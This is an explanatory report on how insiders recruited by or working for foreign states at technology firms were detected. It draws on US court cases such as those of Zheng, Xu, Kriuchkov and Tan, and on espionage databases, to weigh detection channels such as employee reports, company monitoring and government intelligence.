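# How state-recruited insiders in technology firms were detected

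## What is a state-recruited insider, and what counts as detecting one?

A government that wants a foreign company's technology can license it, break into the company's computers, or recruit someone inside to hand it over. American courts have dealt with insiders who took documents on jet engines, radio filters for phones, coatings for drink cans and the hardware on which Google trains its AI models. Many of the known cases involve China, partly because US prosecutors have focused on it. How these insiders were discovered is less well known than what they took. Sometimes a colleague raised concerns, sometimes the company noticed that files were being taken, and sometimes the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) found them while investigating someone else.

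A state-recruited insider is a person with authorised access to a firm who takes its information at the request, or with the knowing support, of a foreign state. Dongfan Chung, who worked for the aerospace firm Rockwell and later for Boeing between 1973 and 2002, is among the clearest cases on public record. According to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study by the Washington think tank ITIF that draws heavily on court papers, Chinese aviation bodies sent Chung lecture topics and technical questions. He passed manuals to an aircraft company through the Chinese consulate in San Francisco, and an official arranging one of his trips suggested cover stories. When the FBI searched his house in 2006, it found more than 250,000 pages from Rockwell, Boeing and other defence contractors.

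Nobody recruited Chung in the usual sense, though. In 1979 he wrote to an institute in Harbin and offered his help. "Recruited" has to cover volunteers whom a state then puts to work, because they are common. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, looked at 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences after 1990 and found that 60% had volunteered. Family or friends had recruited about 16%, and an intelligence service had recruited only about a quarter. Most of these people dealt in government secrets, so the proportions may differ in companies.

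### Four people who are easily mistaken for one

The employee who steals for a new job is the most familiar neighbour. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, collected 29 cases in which an insider used computers to steal intellectual property from an American organisation for a foreign beneficiary. In 11 of them the insider had made the offer himself, hoping for a post or a profit, and got no apparent help with the theft. In the other 18 the foreign organisation played some part or at least knew, and in six of those it had made the first contact and supplied money or technical means. (A foreign organisation may be an ordinary competitor, so these are not 18 state cases.)

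Applying to a state talent programme can come close to taking orders from that state if the applicant can prove his expertise only with his employer's documents. Yu Long, who worked at the United Technologies Research Center, applied to the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese state scheme that pays experts abroad to bring their knowledge to China. According to ITIF, the Chinese side asked him for documents from his work to support the claims in his application.

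Another kind of insider is the founder who seeks state money. Xiaoqing Zheng designed turbine seals at GE Power, a division of General Electric, and helped launch two companies in China to make turbine seals. The federal appeals court that reviewed his conviction, in *United States v. Zheng* (2d Cir. 2024), describes how he sought funds from provincial and city governments and kept officials informed, while e-mailing GE drawings to himself and to his nephew in China, who was also his business partner. One message between the two men reported that a provincial committee had approved an investment of 50 million. The state was an investor whom Zheng wanted to please, but in the court's account no official asks for GE's drawings or is shown to have known where they came from.

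An employee who acts as a criminal's accomplice sells access to people who want money. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed customer-support staff abroad to copy customer data, then used the data to try to extort the company. As in recruitment by an intelligence service, an outsider finds and pays an employee, but a government need not have an interest in the result.

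A worker hired under a false identity may well be working for a state, but the state placed him in the firm instead of recruiting an existing employee. KnowBe4, an American security-training firm, reported in July 2024 that a software engineer it had just hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. In such cases there is no approach for an honest employee to report, and the best chance of catching the worker comes at the job interview or when the firm ships the laptop.

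### Two offences, and why the label misleads

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes the theft of trade secrets under two sections. A trade secret is, roughly, information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains how the sections differ.

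Section 1832, trade-secret theft, requires that the thief intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Section 1831, economic espionage, doesn't require harm to the owner or a link to commerce. Instead, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or its "instrumentality", a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic. For an individual, economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and trade-secret theft up to 10 years and $250,000. Either maximum fine rises to twice the gain or loss if that is more.

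The only foreign-state element in section 1831 is therefore what the defendant intended or knew. Zheng argued on appeal that the offence required proof of intelligence activity that a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated. The Second Circuit disagreed and wrote that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as one whom a government recruits and handles. This is a sensible reading of the statute, but it means that a conviction for economic espionage doesn't establish that any state did anything.

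The economic espionage label can also be too narrow. Counting only economic espionage cases would leave out Weiqiang Zhang, a rice breeder at the American firm Ventria Bioscience. He helped arrange a visit by a Chinese crop-research delegation, and border officers found seeds in the delegation's luggage as it left. ITIF reports that he was convicted of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and of moving stolen property.

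Prosecutors have several reasons to prefer section 1832 or a lesser charge, the most obvious being that these are easier to prove. Files on a private laptop can show theft, but showing what a defendant believed about a foreign government takes evidence such as letters, payments or applications. Some of that evidence may be abroad or in intelligence files that agencies do not want to disclose in court. At Zheng's trial, the government called a political scientist to explain how the Chinese state relates to companies and universities. The jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven.

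Section 1831 cases also need approval from the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to *Economic Espionage*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. The Congressional Research Service notes that trade-secret theft cases no longer need this kind of approval.

The heavier charge may not lead to a longer sentence. Zheng received 24 months, far below the maximum under either section. Wire fraud, which often fits the same conduct, carries up to 20 years. Other substitutes include computer fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and Zheng's indictment also included a count of lying to investigators. Prosecutors can still charge both main offences when they think they can prove them, and in 2025 a jury convicted a fibre-laser expert of both (Justice Department, 2025). But ambitious cases can last for years. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old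 Economic Espionage Case*, a law firm's commentary, records that the government gave up its prosecution of the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group in July 2026.

### How a recruitment runs, and what it leaves behind

Recruitment can be broken into five steps: spotting, approach, small paid favours, tasking and delivery. A volunteer such as Chung skips the early ones. The attempt to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation shows most of the five steps. This engineer was not Zheng, who worked in a different GE division.

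Yanjun Xu was a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian foreign intelligence service. According to ITIF, an official of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics wrote to the engineer through LinkedIn and invited him to give a research talk on highly technical topics, including the latest uses of GE Aviation's signature engine material. An e-mail signed by the official came from one of Xu's own accounts. Xu then met the engineer in person, introduced himself as a representative of a provincial science association, and took over as handler, the officer who directs a source. In early 2018 he told the engineer that he was finding out which technology was wanted. He then asked the engineer to bring a directory of his files to a meeting in Europe on a hard drive. Belgian authorities arrested Xu when he came to collect it.

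Collins and colleagues describe an anonymous case in which the money is easier to follow. A senior research engineer accepted an invitation to lecture in the country of his birth, and during the trip a foreign organisation offered him a consultancy. Over more than five years it paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets. There is no record of a state's involvement, but a state could use the same steps, each of which leaves a different trace.

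| Step | What happens | Trace | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | The recruiter looks through professional networks, conference lists or talent-programme applications | Notes and searches on the recruiter's side | A foreign intelligence source, such as a defector or an intercepted message |
| Approach | An invitation, a flattering message, an introduction | The message itself, a trip abroad | The employee; a colleague who hears of it; the employer, if staff must declare talks; a border agency |
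| Small paid favours | A lecture fee, travel costs, a consultancy | Payments, an undeclared second job | The employee; a bank; sometimes a colleague or the employer |
| Tasking | Questions narrow to particular files or designs | Messages with the handler, searches outside the person's own work | The employee; the employer, through file logs; a foreign intelligence source |
| Delivery | The insider copies material and hands it over | Copied or e-mailed files, luggage, a meeting | The employer; a colleague; a border agency |

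The traces are weaker than they look in the table. The engineer in the consultancy case had his payments sent to relatives, so a bank that watched only his account would have missed them. Of the post-1990 offenders whom Herbig studied, 68% received no payment. The employer usually gets its first clear evidence when the insider is already passing on the information. Before then, the best-placed witness is the employee who was approached, provided he is honest about it.

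### From first lead to verdict

Detection has four steps, often carried out by different people. The first lead is the earliest piece of information that makes someone look at a particular insider. Confirmation shows that the insider is taking material. Attribution links the activity to a state. The last step is proof in court, and many cases never reach court.

Zheng's case went through all four, though attribution extended only to the companies he was building. In November 2017 the FBI's Cincinnati office, working on an unrelated investigation, learned that he had given a talk that summer at a university in Nanjing. The Second Circuit does not say which investigation this was, but Xu had approached the GE Aviation engineer through the same university. The FBI suspected that the talk contained GE's information and told the company. GE's security staff then found more than 400 encrypted files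 on his work computer and, in June 2018, installed monitoring software on it without his knowledge. Confirmation came about three weeks later, when the software recorded him encrypting 40 design and test files, which he disguised and sent to his private e-mail address. The evidence for attribution came largely from a search of his home on 1 August 2018, which turned up funding documents and messages about local officials. The jury reached its verdict in March 2022.

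This report classifies each case by the lead that first prompted someone to look, even if another source later produced the best evidence, because that is what matters to a company wondering how it would find such a person. GE's software recorded Zheng, but the company installed it because of the FBI's tip, so his case does not count as a success for company monitoring.

Applying the rule takes some judgement. ITIF reports that GE's corporate security learned in 2014 that Zheng had copied 19,020 files to a thumb drive. He kept his job, and in 2016 GE told him that his Chinese company did not immediately appear to be a conflict of interest. The appeals court describes no inquiry that grew out of the 2014 copying, so it counts as a missed signal. A harder problem is that the first lead can stay secret. When a court paper begins with the FBI "learning" something, the information may have come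 from an intelligence source.

Sorted in this way, the first leads fall into five detection channels:

- reports by employees, about an approach to themselves or about a colleague
- undercover stings and double agents (a double agent is someone whom the recruiter takes for his own source but who works for the other side)
- the company's own monitoring, including data-loss alerts, which are automatic warnings that files are being copied, sent or opened in an unusual way
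- travel, money and outside jobs
- intelligence that only governments hold

The comparison includes a case if someone with authorised access to a technology firm took its information for a foreign beneficiary, or if a recruiter tried to get such a person to do so. There must also be a court record or an official release, and the public record must give at least a fair idea of where the first lead came from. Cases in which no one has shown state involvement are included and labelled as such, because an alert about copied files works the same way whoever the files are for. All of these cases were detected, so they are limited evidence about those that were not.

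The state link then gets one of three grades. It is proven when a court finding or a guilty plea rests on evidence that a state body asked for the material or knowingly supported the taking, as with Chung. It is alleged when prosecutors or other officials claim this but no court has tested the claim. For instance, an American indictment accuses two employees at the Chinese office of a French aerospace firm of working with Xu's ministry, and on the indictment alone that link is alleged. One employee allegedly infected the firm's computers, and the other, who managed its IT security, allegedly passed on news of the internal investigation.

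The remaining grade, "not shown", covers Zheng, because an investor's interest in his companies is not evidence that officials wanted GE's files. It also covers the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that a judge threw out his espionage convictions for lack of proof that he meant or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but that his trade-secret convictions stand.

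## What do counts of past cases say about how spies are caught?

If most insiders were detected through the same channel, a company would know where to focus its efforts. American researchers have been counting spies since the 1980s, and their files cover well over a hundred people. But the files describe a spy's age, motive, rank and pay in far more detail than when someone first suspected him. Only one of the counts discussed here gives a figure for all the spies caught through a single channel, and it comes from a training text that doesn't list its cases.

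### Cold War spies

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, examined why Americans spied and how they got caught. They built a database of 139 people whom the US government had charged with spying during the Cold War or soon after it, and searched public sources for 40 items of information about each. They give many percentages for motives (money was the main motive in 55% of cases) but very few for how spies were caught. Readers can't calculate the missing percentages from the published case list, which gives names, motives, dates, employers and ranks but not how each person was discovered.

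From 1976 on, at least 16 of the 139 people in the sample (about 12%) telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in to offer secrets for sale. According to Taylor and Snow, the FBI picked up every one of these contacts, met the would-be spies, bought what they had and arrested them. Under the first-lead rule, these cases count as government intelligence, because the FBI's watch on the embassy came first and the undercover meetings only confirmed what it had picked up, though a tally of arrests might list them as undercover stings.

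Other routes to detection appear only as anecdotes. The former wife of John Walker, who ran a spy ring in the US Navy, reported him to the FBI. Another man told a stranger in a bar, an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

The second partial figure, the share of detected spies whom the authorities caught at their first attempt to spy, rose from 23% between 1945 and 1977 to 38% between 1978 and the mid-1990s. Taylor and Snow attribute much of this rise to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents. Between 1965 and 1974, attorneys general approved an average of 177 national security wiretaps and similar measures a year without warrants. The new court approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994.

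The increase fits the timing of the 1978 Act, but the government already wiretapped foreign targets before then. The Act mainly made the results safe to use in court, where judges had sometimes thrown them out. So part of the increase may come from the government being willing to prosecute more of the spies it found, rather than from finding more spies.

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) attributes the rises and falls in the number of known spies mainly to prosecution policy. From 1954 to 1976, a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer an employee suspected of a crime to the Justice Department. Officials generally preferred to stop a spy quietly, since a trial could expose secrets and provoke retaliation against American agents abroad. The Carter administration reversed this approach in 1977. A volunteer spy whom the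 FBI intercepted in 1965 might only have lost his job, and researchers working from newspapers would not have heard of him.

### Who gets caught at the first attempt

Herbig and Wiskoff used a database kept by the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after a run of spy cases. The database covers 150 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2001. Its entry rules are broader than Taylor and Snow's. Besides 114 people who were convicted of espionage offences or admitted intending to spy, it includes 18 whom prosecutors indicted for espionage but pursued for something else, four who killed themselves before trial or sentencing, and 14 who were never prosecuted despite clear evidence against them.

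The report has no table of how these 150 people were discovered. An older study by Jepson (1988), for the Defense Intelligence Agency, recorded how each of 54 spies with links to the Defense Department was discovered. Herbig and Wiskoff review that study and repeat its findings on motive, schooling and age, but none on discovery. In their own report, they come closest to giving a result for one detection method when they discuss background checks. They write that these checks are not designed to find spying in progress and have not done so, and that at least six people passed a re-screening while they were spying. Reports from co-workers led to some arrests, but Herbig and Wiskoff don't give a number.

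The counts do record how long the spying lasted. The authorities stopped 39 people (26%) before they had passed anything. Another 30 spied for less than a year, 49 for between one and five years, and 32 for five years or more. The breakdown below, which combines several of Herbig and Wiskoff's tables, is less encouraging than the 26% alone for anyone worried about recruitment.

| Group | People | Stopped before passing anything | Share |
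|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 73 | 27 | 37% |
| Civilian | 77 | 12 | 16% |
| Volunteers | 94 | 36 | 38% |
| Recruited by family or friends | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 32 | 1 | 3% |

Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which uses a closely related database of 148 cases up to 1998, has the same counts as the first two rows: 27 of 73 military offenders and 12 of 75 civilians. It prints the civilian share as 16.9%, but 12 of 75 is 16.0%. The error is in this one percentage, because the others in that column fit a total of 75, and Herbig and Wiskoff's list of the 39 people by name also contains 12 civilians.

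The people the authorities stopped at once were mostly young and careless. Their median age was 24, compared with 34 for those who succeeded, and three-quarters of the cases occurred in the 1980s. Many did not know that the FBI was watching the Soviet embassy. One sailor called the US Secret Service, apparently because of its name, and tried to sell back code cards he had stolen.

People whom an intelligence service recruited were far more successful, with 31 of the 32 passing information. Herbig and Wiskoff suggest that recruiters take time to assess their candidates. A handler can also arrange safer contact than a telephone call to an embassy. But the figure is high partly because the database counts people as recruited only if they agreed to spy. An engineer who turns a recruiter down and tells his employer never enters it. The figure therefore suggests that recruited insiders are rarely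 caught before they first pass information, but it doesn't show how often recruitment approaches are detected.

The time that spying lasted is also a poor measure of detection delay, the time from the first known theft to the first lead. Taylor and Snow list Robert Lipka, who worked at the National Security Agency, as having spied for nine years, until 1974. *Treason 101*, a US government training series for people with access to secrets, adds that he was arrested in 1996, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence. The recorded time can also be longer than the delay. The FBI identified the CIA officer Aldrich Ames as a Russian source in March 1993 and arrested him in February 1994, so his recorded ten years of spying include most of a year in which investigators already knew about him.

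### The claim about defectors

*Treason 101* reports that about half of the Americans who held a security clearance and were arrested for espionage were caught because of someone on the other side, such as a defector from the foreign intelligence service, an American source still inside it, or a friend there. It also lists routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spy's own mistakes as ways spies are caught.

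The claim may be right, since people who write security training for the government may well have seen files that outside researchers haven't. But the text is undated, gives no number of cases and cites no study, and its use of other figures is a reason for doubt. As evidence for routine monitoring, it states that 26% of cleared Americans arrested in the past 20 years were caught before they could do damage and 47% within their first year. Fischer gives the same two percentages for all 148 offenders since the Second World War, many of whom had no clearance (about a quarter, in Herbig and Wiskoff's data). His table also shows only how long the spying lasted, not whether monitoring or something else ended it.

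About a quarter of known offenders never passed anything, and a source inside the foreign service will seldom know of someone who never reached it. If half of all cases came from such sources, as claimed, they must account for roughly two-thirds of the spies who did deliver. (50 divided by 74 is 68%. This treats cleared offenders and all offenders as alike, which isn't quite true.) That is possible, and it would mean that security staff, colleagues and family on the spies' own side together exposed fewer active spies than disloyal officers on the other side did.

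The text is also meant to warn cleared employees that cleverness won't protect them from American sources inside the service they spy for. A writer with that aim would have little reason to choose a cautious figure.

Even if the claim is right for cleared Americans, it applies poorly to companies. A defector can expose only people his service knew about. If the beneficiary is a rival manufacturer or a start-up the insider founded, there may be no intelligence file for anyone to bring out.

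### Thefts from companies

Collins and colleagues studied 29 thefts by insiders. Nearly all of the insiders wanted to help a competitor or start a business, although 18 of the cases involved some outside influence. The cases came from a database of more than 700 insider incidents at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, a computer security centre. The researchers left out classified and export-controlled material, which excludes much defence work.

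Among the 21 cases with known details, 17 insiders had authorised access to the firm's computer systems, and 11 of them were entitled to see the material they took. The other six had accounts but no permission for that material. The remaining four insiders had no authorised access and got in by bribing colleagues, stealing passwords or tricking people. Nobody whose method is known used malicious software or a technical flaw, so a company that watched only for such attacks would have missed all of them.

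In 27 of the 29 cases the insider tried to hide what he was doing. The researchers defined concealment broadly, counting lying in an exit interview and deleting files. All 27 cases came to light, but this doesn't show how often concealment works, because insiders who hid successfully are not in the database.

Collins and colleagues give no overall count of how the thefts were discovered. They summarise six of the cases, and three of the summaries explain how suspicion began. In all three, it began with something a person noticed or told the firm. No government tip appears in any of them, but the researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample.

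ITIF's 2025 study is much newer and concentrates on China, but it describes cases individually, and only some of the accounts make clear how the inquiry began. Avago, which makes radio filters for phones, learned of its loss when a former employee's old boss visited him in Tianjin and recognised the company's technology in his laboratory. In the case of Xiaorong You, an engineer who took secrets about can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer, ITIF credits the US government with identifying the scheme but doesn't explain how. A table of how these cases were detected would therefore have many blanks, probably more often for detections by government sources than for those by former managers.

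### Why the first lead goes missing

Governments have a practical reason to leave the first lead out of a trial record, which is to protect the method that produced it. During and after the 1940s, American codebreakers in a project called Venona read parts of a collection of Soviet cables. The cables led investigators to the physicist Klaus Fuchs and from him to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a court convicted in 1951 of passing atomic secrets. Prosecutors kept the most damaging evidence against Julius Rosenberg out of the trial to protect the codebreaking. Until Venona became public in 1995, a researcher who coded the first lead from the trial record would have coded it wrongly.

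In William Weisband's case, the need to protect a source prevented an espionage prosecution altogether. Weisband, an Army officer who worked with the codebreakers, had told the Soviets about Venona, and the FBI later identified him through Venona's decrypted cables. He refused to confess, and prosecutors could not mention the cables in court. He served a year in jail for contempt. Neither large database includes him. Taylor and Snow left him out because he was charged only with failing to appear before a grand jury, and Herbig and Wiskoff because most of his spying took place during the Second World War and the years just after it.

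So official accounts probably understate what government intelligence finds, but other features of the counts exaggerate its role in catching spies at technology companies. Most of the people counted did not work for such companies. Of the 148 people in the PERSEREC data whose employment is known, 73 were in uniform, 27 were civil servants, 35 worked for government contractors, and 13 had jobs unrelated to their spying. Even if every contractor counts as a technology firm, such firms account for less than a quarter of the total. Cleared staff work with the secrets that foreign intelligence services most want, and the FBI watches the embassies where they might try to sell them. Taylor and Snow also excluded economic espionage unless the government had charged it under the espionage laws. They give the example of two Connecticut executives who sold advanced materials technology to Indian defence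 bodies and were convicted of breaking export laws.

The other feature is how companies respond when they find someone. A firm that catches an engineer copying designs can dismiss him, get the files back and have him sign an agreement. If it calls the FBI, it may face years of litigation, questions from customers and public discussion of its security. Nobody knows how many firms handle such cases privately. CERT's database would not include them, because it draws on court documents, Justice Department press releases and the media.

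### How a weak channel can fill the courts

An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that foreign states have recruited 200 insiders in technology firms. Government intelligence finds 10% of them, and because the FBI is involved from the start, 80% of those are prosecuted. The firms find another 30% through staff reports and file monitoring, but they deal with most of these cases privately, and only one in ten of these insiders is prosecuted. Nobody finds the other 60%.

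| Who finds them | Insiders found | Share of all 200 | Prosecuted | Share of prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government intelligence | 20 | 10% | 16 | 73% |
| The firms themselves | 60 | 30% | 6 | 27% |
| Nobody | 120 | 60% | 0 | 0% |

Government intelligence found a third as many insiders as the firms did but produced nearly three-quarters of the prosecutions. The number of prosecutions a channel produces is the number of insiders it finds multiplied by the fraction of them who are prosecuted. A researcher who sees only the court cases can't separate these two factors.

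Suppose also that in eight of the 16 government cases, officers searched the insider's luggage at an airport because of a tip that nobody may disclose, so the court papers begin with the search. A count based on the public record would then show eight cases from government intelligence, eight from travel checks and six from the firms. Travel checks would look as productive as government intelligence and more productive than the firms' own efforts, although they provided none of the first leads.

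To correct these distortions, a researcher would need to know how many insiders firms had dismissed without telling anyone and how many were never found. Companies could in principle pool their counts of secret dismissals without identifying anyone, but nobody can count the insiders who were never found. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, mailed a Soviet embassy official an offer to spy in 1985. He is not among the 139 spies whom Taylor and Snow studied in 1997, because the FBI did not arrest him until 2001.

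## When did employees report an approach or a colleague?

We can't rank the detection channels by counting past cases, but individual cases show how each one works. Any company can ask its employees for reports without a government's help. An employee may report that somebody has approached him, or that a colleague is doing something odd. A report of an approach can stop a theft before it begins, because the recruiter depends on the employee who reported it. A report about a colleague usually comes after the colleague has taken something.

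### The offer to a Tesla employee

In August 2020 a Russian visitor, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $500,000 to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer to Tesla's security office and then let the FBI record the rest of the negotiation. Most of the details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), which does not name the company. Fortune (2020) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed Tesla was the target.

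Kriuchkov, who had met the employee in 2016, got his number from a mutual acquaintance and messaged him on WhatsApp on 16 July 2020 to propose a visit. Kriuchkov entered the United States on a tourist visa and spent the first days of August on outings, including a trip to Lake Tahoe, with the employee and two other people. He paid for the outings, saying he had won money gambling at his hotel, and tried to stay out of the photographs.

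On 3 August the two men had dinner and then drank at a bar until it closed. Kriuchkov moved both their phones out of reach and explained why he had really come. He said he worked for a "group" that paid employees to install malware at their own companies. A flood of junk traffic would keep Tesla's security staff busy while the malware copied data, and the group would then threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid. He gave the employee several days to think about it and warned him not to tell anyone.

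By 7 August the FBI was recording their next meeting, in a parked car at a Reno petrol station. The employee's report, Tesla's call to the FBI and the bureau's preparations had therefore taken four days at most. At this meeting the employee said he was worried, asked for $1 million instead of $500,000, and wanted $50,000 in advance. Kriuchkov had to consult the group, and the haggling went on for two more weeks. It gave the FBI a good deal of evidence:

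- On 17 August Kriuchkov telephoned an accomplice, who discussed payment and the installation with the employee.
- On 18 August he agreed to the $1 million but refused an advance, and said the employee would have to describe Tesla's network so that the group could build the malware to fit it.
- On 19 August he reversed himself and promised an advance of about $10,000 in Bitcoin. The FBI had told the employee not to let Kriuchkov set up the Bitcoin wallet, so that agents could create it and have access to it.
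- On 21 August he handed over a phone for contact with the group, but said that the project was delayed and that the money would come later.

Authorities arrested Kriuchkov on 22 August, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Indicted for Attempting to Recruit Tesla Employee to Install Malware*. Nobody had installed the malware on Tesla's network by then. Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

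Kriuchkov was recruiting for criminals, and no link to a state has been shown. Prosecutors described the whole plot as a ransom scheme. The closest thing to a government connection in the complaint is the employee's report that Kriuchkov said one of the group's hackers held a senior post at a Russian government bank.

Kriuchkov's method still resembled a state recruiter's. He used an old acquaintance, generous hospitality, a private talk and a separate phone for messages. The agent who wrote the affidavit, a counterintelligence investigator, described the phone instructions as a plan for hiding contact between a handler and his recruit. But Kriuchkov made reporting easier than a patient intelligence officer would have. Within three days of his first visit, he openly asked the employee to commit a crime, before the employee had done anything he would need to hide.

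Other employees may have accepted similar offers. To calm the Tesla employee, Kriuchkov claimed that his group had used an insider at every company it attacked, and that the insider from its oldest project, three and a half years earlier, still worked at the same firm. He had good reason to invent this record. But if even part of it was true, he had made similar offers at several companies, and only one person is known to have reported him to company security.

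### State approaches that end without a trial

When an employee reports a state recruiter, there may be nobody to arrest. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, published in June 2026 by the domestic security services of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), describes how Chinese military intelligence recruits online. The recruiters pose as consultants or personnel managers and claim to be based outside China. An employee who reports one can give investigators a false name, an account on a job site and perhaps a payment record.

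An employee who turns down a state recruiter and tells someone has committed no offence, and the company has lost nothing. An agency may also prefer to keep the case quiet, for example because it wants the employee to continue as a double agent. The number of trials is therefore a poor guide to how many employees have reported an approach.

Many insiders also never receive an approach they could report. Most of the offenders in Herbig's study had volunteered. Family or friends had recruited some of the others, and it is harder to report a relative or friend than a stranger. If the pattern is similar in companies, reports of approaches can expose only a minority of insiders, and the rest can be reported only if a colleague notices something.

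### Colleagues who noticed something

Colleagues are usually nearby when a theft happens. Collins et al. studied 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries, and the time of day is known for 20. The insider took material only during working hours in 14 of these and only outside them in one. But copying a file looks much like ordinary engineering work, so colleagues need a more visible sign to suspect a theft.

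On 11 January 2019, a co-worker at Apple told security staff that Jizhong Chen, a hardware engineer on the company's driverless-car project, was taking photographs in a restricted area. According to RANE, a risk-analysis firm, Apple then found about 100 photographs from inside the facility on Chen's phone, hundreds of photographs of his computer screen on his personal laptop, and some 2,000 files he had copied to the laptop and an external drive. Apple suspended him and called the FBI, whose agents arrested him as he was preparing to fly to China on 22 January.

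Chen told the FBI that he had copied the files as insurance, because Apple had put him on a performance plan in December 2018 and he feared for his job. Apple's investigators found that he had been storing company material on his laptop since he joined in June. He had also applied for a job at a Chinese driverless-car company and did not mention this when Apple questioned him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (2019). It is unclear whether that company gave him any instructions, so the state link is "not shown". The theft is also only alleged. Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending in early 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

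RANE suggests that Apple's controls may have led Chen to take photographs. Six months earlier, prosecutors had charged Xiaolang Zhang, another engineer on the same project, who had downloaded large amounts of data. Apple may have restricted its databases more tightly afterwards. An employee who can't download a document may photograph it on the screen, where colleagues nearby can see him. This is a plausible explanation for the photographs, but not for the 2,000 files that Chen copied without anyone stopping him.

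Business Insider credits Apple's secrecy training instead. About 5,000 people knew of the project, and only 1,200 could enter the building. Training may well have helped, and so may the news of Zhang's arrest, but a single report isn't enough to separate their effects. Neither prompted a report during the seven months when Chen was allegedly storing files.

In another of Collins and colleagues' cases, a competitor's suspiciously fast technical progress led an employee of an American manufacturer to report someone he suspected. A disgruntled senior research associate at the manufacturer had sold its secrets to three executives of the competitor, which was in the country of his birth. He made more than 15 trips to exchange storage devices for cash, posing as the competitor's consultant. Progress like this can raise suspicion only after the competitor has used the stolen information. A court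 sentenced the associate to more than a year in prison.

The engineer who took a foreign company's consultancy fees for more than five years was discovered when his employer interviewed a former worker of that company for a job. The former worker played the same role as a defector who identifies a spy. A firm can't find such a witness on demand, but firms often hire from their competitors. The secrets he stole were worth an estimated $45 million or more. The engineer received probation and home detention, and the foreign company was fined over $4 million.

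The state link is "not shown" in both manufacturing cases, because the known beneficiaries were foreign companies and there is no record of government involvement.

Employees may also notice something without reporting it. A third manufacturer sent a chemist abroad to work with one of its subsidiaries, and a co-worker noticed that he was unusually interested in a foreign competitor. Collins and colleagues do not say whether the co-worker told anyone at the time. The firm examined the chemist's laptop only after he resigned abruptly a few weeks later, and found a hidden file containing 44 gigabytes of unauthorised data.

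### A colleague who came second

Hongjin Tan, a battery researcher at the oil company Phillips 66, can easily seem to be another insider whom a colleague exposed. In the security company Digital Guardian's version of the case, which retells an account the FBI gave in 2020, Tan told a co-worker over dinner that he was leaving for a job in China, and Phillips 66 then called the FBI.

The events in the U.S. Department of Justice's affidavit in *United States of America v. Hongjin Tan* are in a different order. Tan resigned on the morning of 12 December 2018. He told his supervisor that he was going home to his ageing parents and had no job offer yet but was talking to some Chinese battery companies. In response, Phillips 66 cut off his access, reviewed his computer activity, and found that he had opened hundreds of files and copied restricted ones to his own thumb drive. Some described how to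 make a product that had earned the company an estimated $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion. His supervisor confirmed that none of the copied material was part of his job.

Phillips 66 sent Tan home at once. That afternoon he texted his supervisor that he still had a "memory disk" with lab data and reports, and asked whether he could keep reading them. He returned the drive within about an hour of being asked to. Phillips 66 recovered company files from it that he had deleted the day before he resigned.

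A company representative called the FBI at 12.19 p.m. Eastern time on 13 December. Tan had dinner with a former co-worker that day, and the co-worker reported the conversation on 14 December. The affidavit is the better evidence because the agent swore to it about a week after the events and gave exact times. The first lead was therefore Tan's resignation, which prompted a check of his files, so the case belongs under company monitoring.

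The co-worker's report was still useful, because it contradicted what Tan had told his supervisor. Over dinner Tan had told the co-worker that he had interviewed with a Chinese company in September and had been in constant contact with it since graduate school. Southwest Ledger's *Chinese national admits theft of files from energy company in Oklahoma* identifies the company as Xiamen Tungsten. On 19 December the FBI found a job agreement from the company, dated two months earlier, on Tan's work laptop. The salary was 800,000 yuan, with another 400,000 on starting for "introducing the talent".

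The FBI agent interpreted the 400,000 yuan as payment for something Tan had supplied. But the wording came from a rough translation, and Chinese employers commonly use "introducing talent" to mean hiring skilled people, so the money could equally have been a signing bonus. Tan pleaded guilty to stealing, transmitting and possessing a trade secret, and a court sentenced him to 24 months in prison. The complaint charged only trade-secret theft and did not allege that a government body had asked for anything, so his state link is also "not shown".

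### Why people speak up or stay silent

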